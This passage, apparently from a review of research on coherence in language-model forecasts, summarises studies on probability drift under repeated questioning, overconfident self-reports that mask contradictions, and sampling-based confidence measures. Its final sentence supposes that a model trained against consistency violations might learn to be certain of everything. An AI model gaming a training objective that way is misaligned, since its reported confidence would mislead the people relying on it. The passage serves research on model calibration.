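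*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of incoherence. A coherent forecaster shouldn't expect its probabilities to drift in a predictable direction just because it answers the same question again. When models gave a series of answers to one multiple-choice question, their probabilities drifted at first and then settled. Kim and colleagues reduced the early drift, without making the models less accurate, by including sample answers in the prompt and training the models to be more consistent.

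Overconfidence can also keep the tests from detecting contradictions. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared ways of measuring a model's confidence in its answers to factual questions. When they asked the model how likely its answer was to be correct, it nearly always reported near-certainty, even when the answer was wrong. This made it appear consistent. For example, the probability of getting a two-step question right should equal the probability of getting the first step right times the probability of then getting the second right, which holds if the model reports a probability of 1 for all three.

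Matta and colleagues then had the model answer each question 16 times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. This measure predicted correctness better and revealed many more contradictions. Suppose one question asks where a film's director was born, and another names the director and asks only for the birthplace. The second should be at least as easy, but on 31% of such pairs the model was more confident about the first. Some of these may not be contradictions in the model's beliefs, because how often it repeats an answer may not match how likely it thinks the answer is.

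Asking another model to think step by step reduced its violations of the rule for two-step questions by 41%, but it remained almost as sensitive to rewording. Matta and colleagues propose training models directly against such violations. Dragonevskiy's results suggest that this training would also need to reward accuracy, or the model might learn to be certain of everything.
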